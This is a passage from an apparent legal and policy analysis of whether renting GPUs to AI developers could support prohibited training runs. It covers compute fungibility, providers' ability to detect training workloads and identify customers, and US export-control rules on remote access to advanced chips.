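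Reinforcement learning weakens this limit. A model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and chips in different places can do it separately as long as they regularly receive the updated model. Denain and Wu call reinforcement learning "inference-heavy" and assume that it uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for the earlier stages of training. These figures are assumptions in a cost estimate and don't show what share of a run's GPU-hours goes to producing attempts, but they suggest that u depends on the kind of training as well as on the hardware. If only a fifth of the freed chips are in large clusters, 3 million freed GPU-hours might add 600,000 to a conventional run, while a run that is mainly reinforcement learning might be able to use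 nearly all 3 million.

Renting chips might also indirectly help a developer do a prohibited run, even if none of the chips that run its chatbot are suitable for it. The developer could move the chatbot to the rented chips, move small experiments to the chatbot's old chips, and use its large research cluster for the prohibited run. Many developers probably have experiments they could move, since most R&D compute doesn't go to final runs.

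Finally, the rental has to last long enough. A training run may need its chips continuously for months, so a developer would take a risk by moving its chatbot to rented chips that it might soon lose. A one-year lease would remove most of that risk, but renting GPUs by the hour would not. Even a large agreement may not be a long commitment. Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but Cape Fear Advisors points out that either company can end them on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

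### Developers that own no chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) states that cloud partners own virtually all of the hardware OpenAI and Anthropic use. If the formula is read literally, B would be zero for such a company, and no lease could free any capacity.

A developer can reassign rented chips as well as its own unless something stops it, so the capacity that further renting can free depends on how much permitted work runs on chips the developer controls. Suppose one provider rents a developer 10 million GPU-hours a month with no limits on their use, and a second provider adds 3 million for permitted work only. The developer can move up to 3 million GPU-hours of permitted work to the second provider and use the freed time on the first provider's chips for a prohibited run. A conduct-based offense could then reach the first provider if it knew about the run. If the developer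 owned those chips instead, no provider would be supplying the run directly, and fungibility would be the only argument for punishing anyone who rents to the developer.

If every lease limits the developer to permitted work and the developer complies, renting more GPUs frees no capacity for prohibited training. The developer could carry out a prohibited run only by breaking a lease, which is diversion rather than fungibility. How likely a provider is to notice the breach depends on what it can learn about its customers' work.

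Some inference runs on chips that the developer doesn't control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to reassign this capacity to research. It estimates that such sales took up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Because the developer never controls the chips, this arrangement protects well against diversion, but it doesn't prevent substitution. If a developer moves its existing customers to a cloud company's platform, the chips that used to serve them become available for other work.

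### What economists have found about foreign aid

Economists have studied a similar problem in foreign aid for decades. When a donor pays for schools in a poor country, the government may shift its own education money to something else, such as its army. Unlike the Supreme Court, economists have tried to measure how often this happens.

Their results vary widely. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) found that loans for agriculture, education and energy led governments to reduce their own spending in those areas, while loans for transport and communication did not. *Public Financing of Health in Developing Countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) estimated that each dollar of health aid to a government reduced its own health spending by 43 cents to $1.14, while health aid to private organizations had no such effect. Batniji and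 Bendavid (2012) reexamined the health data and found that the displacement was not robust to removing outliers. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Van de Sijpe, 2013) found that technical cooperation, such as foreign experts, displaced little of the government's own spending on health or education. This kind of aid mostly bypasses the government's budget.

Full fungibility is therefore a poor default assumption, even for money. If the 43-cent estimate applied to the developer in the example, the developer would move 1.29 million GPU-hours of permitted work off its own chips after renting 3 million. With u at 1, prohibited training would rise to 5.29 million GPU-hours instead of 7 million.

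This is only an illustration, and a developer might behave differently from a government. Ministries defend their budgets and voters notice when a clinic closes, whereas a developer's managers can reassign chips in an afternoon without the chatbot's users noticing. A developer determined to carry out a prohibited run would probably move more than 43% of the capacity it could. However, GPU-hours for a specified use are more like a foreign expert's services than a check to the finance ministry, and Van de Sijpe's results suggest that support of that kind displaces less of the recipient's own spending.

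### GPU-hours compared with money

A developer can't save GPU-hours the way it can save money, so it has to use the freed chips while the lease lasts. Reselling weakens this limit because the developer can turn spare rented hours into cash. According to Faisal, startups do this because their servers cost money even when idle between training runs. A ban on subletting would prevent such resale.

Providers also meter GPU-hours, so S is known precisely. The developer's records should show B and whether it fell after the lease began. Nobody had figures like these for the PKK. If permitted work on the developer's own chips drops by 3 million GPU-hours in the month that a 3-million-hour lease starts, and the chatbot has as many users as before, the developer has almost certainly substituted the leased chips for its own.

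A contract can restrict what rented chips do, and it could also address substitution. School districts in the United States must use federal education grants to supplement state and local money, not to replace it. A similar term in a lease could require the developer in the example to keep 6 million GPU-hours of permitted work on its own chips. The 3 million rented hours could then serve only additional work, and prohibited training would stay at 4 million. To enforce this term, the provider would need records from chips it doesn't own and would have to allow for ordinary declines in the chatbot's business. Few providers would want that job, but a regulator that approved leases to listed developers might be able to do it.

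### Could a developer keep a firewall?

An AI developer could build the kind of firewall that the Court found missing in terrorist groups. It could keep permitted work and other training on separate chips, with separate accounts and staff, and let outsiders inspect the records. Large developers already do some of this bookkeeping. Anthropic's prospectus divides its compute bill between R&D and serving customers, and securities law punishes companies for misleading investors in such documents.

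However, a firewall would conflict with how developers like to work. Software like Anthropic's is valuable because it can send any job to whichever chips suit it best. Separate fleets would leave some chips idle while others were overloaded, which is expensive when compute is scarce. A firewall between chips would also leave other links between the two sides of the business intact. Profit from a chatbot can pay for training, and engineers who learn to run the chatbot efficiently can use the same skills to produce attempts for reinforcement learning.

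The developers most willing to accept a firewall are probably those that least need one. A developer that a government has listed for secretly carrying out a prohibited run has shown that it will hide what its chips are doing, so its records would be hard to trust. The Court's reasoning about secretive organizations fits that developer fairly well, but it fits much less well for a public company that missed an authorization deadline and has opened its logs to inspectors. Congress could therefore let a listed developer rent GPUs for permitted work once an independent auditor had confirmed the firewall.

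### Legitimacy and relations with other countries

Roberts's other two main reasons for banning peaceful support, that it lends a group legitimacy and strains relations with allies, don't depend on freed resources. A lease from a well-known provider could make a developer look more legitimate. Investors may take a large compute contract as a sign that the business is sound, and researchers want to work where there are plenty of chips.

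Still, this reason is weak for compute. The PKK's peaceful activities could improve the reputation of a group known for killing people, but a developer's chatbot is a lawful product that already has customers. Renting out chips also expresses little approval, since providers serve thousands of companies whose aims they know nothing about. Breyer's objection applies too, since a newspaper that praised the chatbot would probably improve the developer's reputation more than a lease would.

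The concern about allies could apply almost unchanged if the ban on certain training runs came from an international agreement. Suppose a foreign developer broke the agreement and an American company kept renting it GPUs for its chatbot. The other governments might suspect that the lease was helping the prohibited run, and they would have no simple way to check. Roberts wrote that allies would "hardly be mollified" by the explanation that support was only for legitimate activities, and the governments in this case seem at least as likely to react that way. The United States might therefore want to stop the lease even if the developer owned no chips and the lease freed nothing for the run. This argument would be much harder to make if the agreement expressly allowed leases for permitted work.

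## What can a compute provider find out about its customers and their work?

A compute provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. With some effort, it can probably also tell whether the customer is training a model. The provider will find it much harder to learn whether the training is prohibited, which matters for a conduct-based offense, or who ultimately controls the customer, which matters for a designation-based one.

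### What providers see without reading customer data

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how providers could help enforce AI rules. They studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers about the data they collect. The table summarizes their findings.

| Records | Do providers have them? | What the records can reveal |
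|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, payment card and internet address | Yes | Who the customer claims to be |
| Billing records | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use, and traffic between machines | Yes | Which machines are working together, and roughly what kind of work they are doing |
| Readings from individual chips, such as how busy they are | Some do | The kind and amount of work in more detail |
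| The customer's code and data | No | What model the customer is training, and on what |

A customer who gives a false name can still hardly falsify the number of chips on the bill, which limits how much computing the customer can have done. For example, a 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Heim and colleagues estimated that such a run would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. If the 2,000 GPUs in the running example were H100s, they would need 90 months. A provider could therefore rule out a run of that size from the invoice alone, unless the customer was also renting chips elsewhere.

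Chip count and duration also give a rough idea of the kind of work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that large training runs are unusual in using thousands of chips for many days. But running a popular chatbot can also use thousands of chips for months, and a customer can split a large job into smaller ones. The size of a job is therefore mostly useful for deciding which customers to examine more closely.

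### Telling training from inference

During training, the chips usually process a batch of data, exchange results so that they can all update the model in the same way, and then start on the next batch. Inference has no such regular cycle, because users' requests arrive at different times and vary in length. This difference appears in both network traffic and power use.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Huawei's cloud business has used since October 2024 to find out why customers' training jobs are running slowly. The system records which machines exchange data, when and how much, but not what the data contains. GPUs working on one job communicate only with each other, so the system can group them into jobs, then use the repeated bursts of traffic to mark each training step. From one minute of traffic, it identified the jobs and how each divided its work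 among the GPUs with 100% accuracy. But the platform is for training, so the system did not have to distinguish training from inference.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether nine basic readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature and memory use, could be used to distinguish training from other work. They sampled the readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as video rendering, on nine GPU models. A classifier, software that learns categories from labeled examples, separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. This works partly because training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, since the chips must also calculate how to adjust the model.

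Whoever controls a machine's software could falsify these readings. That is a bigger problem for a government that distrusts a provider than for a provider that runs its own machines. A sensor on the power cable avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before.

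A provider that leases chips only for inference could use a different test, based on the current its GPUs draw. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) trained a detector on recordings of a customer's declared work and had it flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second segments that contained training, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used one chip and a small model, and the detector depends on the recordings being complete and honest. At the same false-alarm rate, 2,000 separately monitored GPUs would produce about 5,500 false alarms a day. However, a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain, and a provider could wait to act until many chips raised an alarm together.

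Training may even be detectable from the power use of a whole data center. In simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a detector found at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate when the operator was not hiding anything. The detector looks for the regular rhythm of training steps, so other computing with a similar rhythm can also set it off. The researchers had no measurements from a real facility, so this is weaker evidence than the tests on physical chips.

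Even with these accuracy rates, classifiers could produce many false accusations. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were training, the classifier would flag about 10 training jobs and 30 others, so three quarters of its alerts would be wrong. Repeating the test would help only if the errors were random, and an unusual inference job might look like training every time. Heim and colleagues cited a 2022 study in which classifiers sorted AI workloads by model type with 95% accuracy, and warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if providers had to report customers to a regulator.

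Classification is also less accurate when customers try to hide their work. Rahman and Tajdari found that accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguises that their classifier had not been trained on. Customers can also split work among several providers so that none sees all of it.

The line between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate as their computing patterns converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes them. If a provider's chips were used only to generate a model's attempts at tasks, the provider could see only inference, even though it was contributing to a training run.

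### Is the training prohibited?

Even if the provider correctly concludes that all 2,000 GPUs are working on one large training run, this doesn't show that the run is prohibited. Authorized and unauthorized runs can look identical on a power meter, and the provider can't tell from network traffic whether the developer is building a weather model or one that the law forbids. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could not check details such as the training data or the model's design without access to the customer's code or data. Some chips have secure areas that might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

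How much a provider can find out therefore depends on how the law defines prohibited training. If the definition depends on the amount of computing, billing records help a lot. If it depends on authorization, the provider can ask for the permit and check it with the regulator. Heim and colleagues similarly suggested that providers could withhold chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government of a large run. Checking a document is much easier than interpreting a power signal, and the provider can do it before the run starts. But if the law prohibits training for certain purposes, or training models with certain abilities, the provider mostly has to rely on what the developer says, and even the developer may not know what a model can do until after training.

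In a prosecution for a conduct-based offense, monitoring would rarely prove what the provider knew when it signed the lease, because it reveals a run only once the run has begun. It could prove that the provider kept supplying chips after learning about the run. A single classifier alert is probably too weak to count as knowledge, but a provider that believed the alerts and switched off the monitoring to avoid learning more might be willfully blind.

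### Who is the customer?

None of this would matter much under a designation-based offense, which depends on who rents the chips. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities under "know-your-customer" rules. Comparing a name with a list is easy, but identifying the beneficial owner (the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer) is difficult. A listed developer might use a shell company, which has no real business of its own, or get access through someone else's verified account.

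A provider can afford to investigate a customer who pays $3.9 million a month, but not everyone who rents a GPU for $2.74 an hour. Heim and colleagues point out that few customers rent enough chips for the most advanced AI work. They suggest that providers copy the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on beneficial owners. This would catch many simple disguises, but a determined, well-funded customer might still get through.

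A provider that sells to a reseller may know the reseller well and still not know who uses the chips. The contract can require the reseller to identify its own customers, but the provider then depends on the reseller to do this honestly and competently. A provider that wanted more certainty could refuse to let customers resell large amounts of computing power.

In 2023 US cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before giving access to advanced AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such a duty for customers who use more than a certain amount of computing power. Providers would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched profiles the government considered high-risk. The government could then order them to refuse particular customers. Egan and Heim preferred this to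 banning all Chinese customers from American cloud services. A provider can measure remote access and cut it off at any time, but a government can't recall a chip after export.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of all foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, payment method and internet addresses, according to Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology.

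The proposed rule rested on two executive orders, one from the end of the first Trump administration and one from the Biden administration. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and Lu's article still described the rule as a draft that fall. A November 2026 export rule on remote access to chips introduced separate due-diligence duties.

### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, shows how long it can take to find out who is really using advanced chips. US authorities are examining whether the company violated export controls. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) describes allegations that Nvidia chips went to China and says the affair has divided the Trump administration.

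The US government has confirmed that the investigation into Megaspeed began in 2024 and that officials carried out an in-person check at the company in June 2025 with local law enforcement, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and that, according to US authorities, Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The alleged transfers to China remain unproven.

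Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it. If Nvidia did stop selling and the import figure is right, the chips presumably came through other sellers or from earlier orders. The figure doesn't show who eventually used them. Even the company's leadership is unclear from the outside. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that Alice Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she had made out.

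Under a list-based offense, a supplier could check Megaspeed's name against the list, find no match, and still not know who would use the chips. Listing Megaspeed would give suppliers a clear instruction, but it would not identify the users or stop them from getting chips through another company. A conduct-based offense could apply without a listing, but a prosecutor would have to prove what the supplier knew about users whom the government itself has spent about two years investigating.

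### Privacy and constitutional limits

A law could require providers to look more closely at what their customers do, but this would raise constitutional problems. Lu examines two, under the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a provider may generally look at its own records for business reasons. But if a law forces a provider to search customers' files, a court might treat the provider as a government agent. Lu compares this with the rules on images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it chose to scan for them.

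A duty to report prohibited training that the provider already knew about would probably be safe for the same reason, but a duty to inspect training data might not be.

A customer's claim to privacy also depends on the kind of data. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the phone numbers a caller dialed, because the caller had voluntarily given them to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of computing purchases and usage in much the same way. Customers have a stronger claim to privacy in data they encrypt, especially if they keep the keys and the provider can't read it. However, the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption does not create a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

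Providers could also object under the First Amendment that mandatory reports force them to speak. Courts often allow the government to require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if this isn't too burdensome. Lu thinks customers' names, payment details, and the size and time of a training run would qualify. A requirement to judge whether a model could be used maliciously would be more vulnerable to challenge, since that judgment is partly a matter of opinion.

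Lu also argues that the government could not make providers write software to get around their own encryption, because this would force them to contradict their public promises about privacy. This argument is less certain, because a similar dispute between Apple and the FBI in 2016 ended before the courts resolved it, and some scholars think purely functional code is not protected speech.

Lu therefore recommends limiting mandatory reports to objective measures of computing use and ordinary transaction records. In the running example, the provider would report that a named company had rented 2,000 H100s for 30 days, without examining its code or data. It is less clear whether a classifier's result counts as an objective measure, because the provider can report as fact that the software flagged a job, but the flag gives only a probability that the job is training.

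The narrower report could help a regulator find developers worth questioning, and it could show that a supposedly small customer was renting far more computing power than it had declared. It would not prove that the training was prohibited. Lu acknowledges that the information easiest to collect lawfully may not reveal the greatest risk. A regulator that needed more could ask the developer to explain its work or, if it suspected a crime, seek a warrant for the data.

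## Which structure do US rules on computing power already use?

The United States has no crime of supplying computing power for prohibited training, but it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. Some of these export rules depend on what the supplier knows about how the chips will be used, as section 2339A does, and others depend on who the customer is, as section 2339B does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules under the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations usually require a license rather than banning a transaction outright, and a supplier breaks the law by going ahead without one.

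### Training models for weapons or military intelligence

The closest match to section 2339A is an end-use control, an export rule triggered by what the exporter knows about how someone will use an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long had such controls for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (May 2025) explains how they apply to AI training.

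A supplier may need a license if it knows that it is helping to train a model for one of those two purposes, and that the model is for a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. Helping can mean exporting chips to a foreign data center that will do the training, or switching chips already abroad to that use. For Americans and American companies, it also includes any contract or service that they know "may assist" the training.

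That last category covers renting, so an American provider that leased 2,000 GPUs to a Shanghai laboratory, knowing that the laboratory would use them to train a model for designing chemical weapons, would need a license even if no chip crossed a border. Such knowledge must be rare, because most large models are general-purpose and a provider that knows a customer is training one seldom knows who will use it later. BIS determined that access to chips for training "has the potential to enable" these uses, but a provider can know of that potential without knowing that any such use will happen.

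BIS can also act without proving knowledge. In the statement, it warns that foreign parties may be added to the Entity List, the government's list of restricted foreign parties, for training models that "could support" such uses, even if nobody has violated the regulations. The same conduct can therefore lead to a penalty if the supplier knew about the use, or to a listing without proof of what the supplier knew.

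### The export definition of knowledge

Part 772 of the regulations defines "knowledge" to include awareness of "a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning others.

The Supreme Court's test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech* is stricter than the export definition, because it also requires deliberate actions to avoid learning the truth. A sales manager's email calling a lease "almost certainly the banned run" would probably meet the export definition, but it would not meet the *Global-Tech* test unless the manager also took a step such as telling staff to skip the customer questionnaire.

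The broad definition determines when a supplier needs a license, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes only willful violations crimes. The maximum sentence is 20 years, the same as under section 2339B. A supplier that ignored a high probability but didn't realize it was breaking the law would normally face only civil penalties. A compute law could likewise combine a broad duty to apply for permission with a narrower crime, which would address some of the worry about imprisoning a provider for a bad guess.

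### A warning about aiding and abetting

BIS also publishes "red flags," warning signs that should prompt an exporter to ask questions. In January 2025, it added one for companies that rent out computing power. Its text appears in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Biden administration's main rule on AI exports.

The red flag concerned the model as well as the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to export the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the most powerful models. According to SemiAnalysis (2025), a semiconductor research firm, the controls applied to models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, about twice as many as Meta's Llama 405B took. A foreign customer could train such a model on rented chips and then copy the weights to another country without a license. BIS warned that this created a "substantial risk" that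 the provider "will have aided and abetted" the violation. It told providers to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one.

This is probably the closest a US agency has come to describing compute rental as grounds for accomplice liability. But it was guidance, and it was stricter than the case law. A court following *Smith & Wesson* would probably require more than an ordinary lease to a customer who later broke the law.

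The red flag had little practical effect. It applied only to customers headquartered outside a group of close allies, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rescission removed the export category for model weights, so the red flag no longer refers to any controlled item.

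### The Entity List and the cloud

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people. Suppliers need a license to send them goods, software or technology that the regulations cover. As with section 2339B, the supplier's liability depends on the recipient, and a harmless purpose is no defense.

Unlike section 2339B, the list did not cover services such as renting out chips. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. BIS reasoned that a remote customer uses the hardware but never receives it. A provider that needed a license to sell one H100 to a listed company could therefore rent 2,000 H100s to that company without a license, unless the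 provider knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

Chinese companies took advantage of this. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese provider. None of this was secret or illegal, and that would still have been true if the chips had been in the United States.

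BIS can restrict such rentals indirectly by attaching conditions to export licenses for the chips, as it did in January 2026 when it reopened a path for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. Under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), a buyer must check its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access, including by parties prohibited under the part of the regulations that contains the Entity List. The conditions apply only to buyers whose chips need that kind of license. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds "mixed signals" in the government's decision to allow these sales while Congress was considering limits on remote access.

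A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary. In 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, including majority-owned subsidiaries. China responded with export restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, although Tan says US tariffs were part of the reason. The two governments then agreed to a one-year truce, and BIS suspended the affiliate rule until November 9, 2026, or later if it prolongs the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security 2025). The episode suggests that a compute law treating a listed developer's subsidiaries as listed would be easy to draft but might be hard to keep in force if the developer's home government could retaliate.

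### Headquarters instead of names

BIS avoided some of the trouble of naming companies by adopting a status rule, which applies to any recipient with a given trait. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in an embargoed country or whose ultimate parent is. The rule applies wherever the company itself is located, so it covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

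Exporters later asked whether this requirement had lapsed along with the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved part of it to another section of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) states that it had not, and that genuine data center operators following the regulations did not have to stop using chips they already had. The Singapore subsidiary still needed a license to buy the chips, but not to rent them.

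### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that gap with a new section of the regulations, 744.24, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The preamble to the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls the section "a logical extension of existing controls." The table compares the section's main features with those of the material-support laws.

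| Feature | Section 744.24 | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's knowledge | Knowledge that the chips will be in a data center serving covered customers | Both laws require knowledge, but more narrowly defined |
| Customer | Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country | Section 2339B, but with no list of names |
| Quantity | More than 12 million aggregate TPP | None |
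| Use | Any use except commercial recommender systems | None; section 2339A covers only support for listed crimes |
| Permission | A license, which BIS considers case by case | The limited advance approvals in section 2339B |

The license requirement applies to exports and transfers of the chips. The rule doesn't make renting an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes it that way. A company shipping chips to a foreign data center needs a license if it knows the data center will give covered customers more than the permitted amount of computing power. The Wiley alert concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud services without entirely overturning it.

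Changing the use of a chip can count as a transfer, which makes the distinction less important. Suppose a Malaysian provider lawfully imports 2,000 H100s for local businesses and a year later leases them all to a Chinese developer. The provider, or whoever makes the change, now needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. According to Morrison Foerster, a chip also remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a server, however small its share of the server's value.

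The provider would need the license even if the Chinese developer used every chip for a chatbot. In this respect, the rule works like a designation-based offense. But the rule would not apply if the developer were French or American, even if the provider knew the developer was planning prohibited training.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it considers them a smaller threat to national security. This kind of permitted-use exception encourages substitution. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips abroad to run its recommendations and use its own chips to train a language model. The exemption is also hard to police. Companies train recommender systems too, so a provider could not identify which customers qualify by using a classifier that only separates training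 from inference.

The threshold covers a single data center or several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Counting linked centers together stops a provider from avoiding the threshold by dividing one large cluster into several smaller ones on paper. It may not stop a developer from renting 700 chips from each of five unconnected providers. Chips spread out this way would suit reinforcement learning better than a conventional training run.

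Data centers that were already serving covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that don't get one may "face future export restrictions." A compute provider depends on new chips, so losing access to them would be a serious penalty even without a fine. The delay also gives customers time to move their work, which section 2339B would not do.

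The same rule requires a license for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. This requirement depends mainly on the destination and needs no proof of what the exporter knows about the final user. The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company, shows why officials might prefer such a rule.

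### How much computing is 12 million aggregate TPP?

Total processing performance, or TPP, measures a chip's speed. It is roughly the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. The threshold is therefore

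12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

In 90 days, 760 chips running continuously provide about 1.6 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $4.5 million at the H100 transaction price. The 2,000 H100s in the running example have an aggregate TPP of 31.6 million, more than two and a half times the threshold. If we count INF Tech's Blackwells and Tencent's B200s as H100s, INF Tech rented about three times the threshold and Tencent about 20 times. The real multiples are higher because those chips are faster.

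Converting this into training compute requires an assumption about efficiency. At 35% of peak speed, the top of Denain and Wu's range for the earlier stages of training, the 760 chips would do

760 × 7.8 million seconds × 989 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

in 90 days. At 15%, the bottom of the range, they would do a little under 10²⁴. A customer with newer chips would get about the same result, because it could rent fewer of them before reaching the threshold.

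That is far below the frontier. If 10²⁶ operations is twice what it took to train Llama 405B, which Meta released in 2024, then 2 × 10²⁴ is about one twenty-fifth of that model's training. The 760 chips would need about 12 years to reach 10²⁶. Leading developers now rarely publish the size of their training runs, but their hardware gives some idea. At the same efficiency, one tenth of the chips that Epoch AI estimated Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than 150 times as many as the 760 chips.

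Still, 760 chips are enough for useful work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. The same training would take about five months at the 760-chip threshold. A company could also use the chips to improve an existing model or serve a fairly large number of users.

The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute but doesn't cap the total, so a patient customer can keep going after 90 days. It is better understood as an exemption for small customers than as a definition of a dangerous training run. A compute offense aimed only at frontier training could use a much higher number. An offense based on total operations would fit the harm better, but the provider would have to add up a customer's use over months and might still miss work done elsewhere.

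### Objections from industry and analysts

Some complaints are about how the government made the rule. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately, with 60 days for public comments afterward. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on the 2018 export law to skip the usual advance notice and comment. The National Security Council and the Treasury Department wrote the rule, not BIS, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen" that before.

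Companies are likely to dispute the details too. Morrison Foerster suggests that they comment on the threshold and on how BIS will combine linked data centers. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable." Suppliers that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice have reason to be concerned about this. A criminal compute law would need to be much clearer about conduct that predates it.

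Analysts at SemiAnalysis object more to the consequences. Days before the rule appeared, Patel, Doug and colleagues supported some restrictions in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026) but wrote that "poorly shaped ones are damaging to US interests." After the rule took effect, Nanos, Patel and Sherman reported in *No Red Flags* (2026) that suppliers and investors were pulling back from anything related to China. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of their article, Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in delayed or canceled cloud business.

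These reports are the best evidence so far of how compute suppliers react to a customer-based rule, but they don't show that suppliers are turning away lawful customers. A supplier that now needs a license has good reason to stop shipping until it gets one, and the delayed business may return. A chilling effect would be easier to see if suppliers kept refusing customers below the threshold, or customers from countries the rule doesn't cover, after the first licenses were granted.

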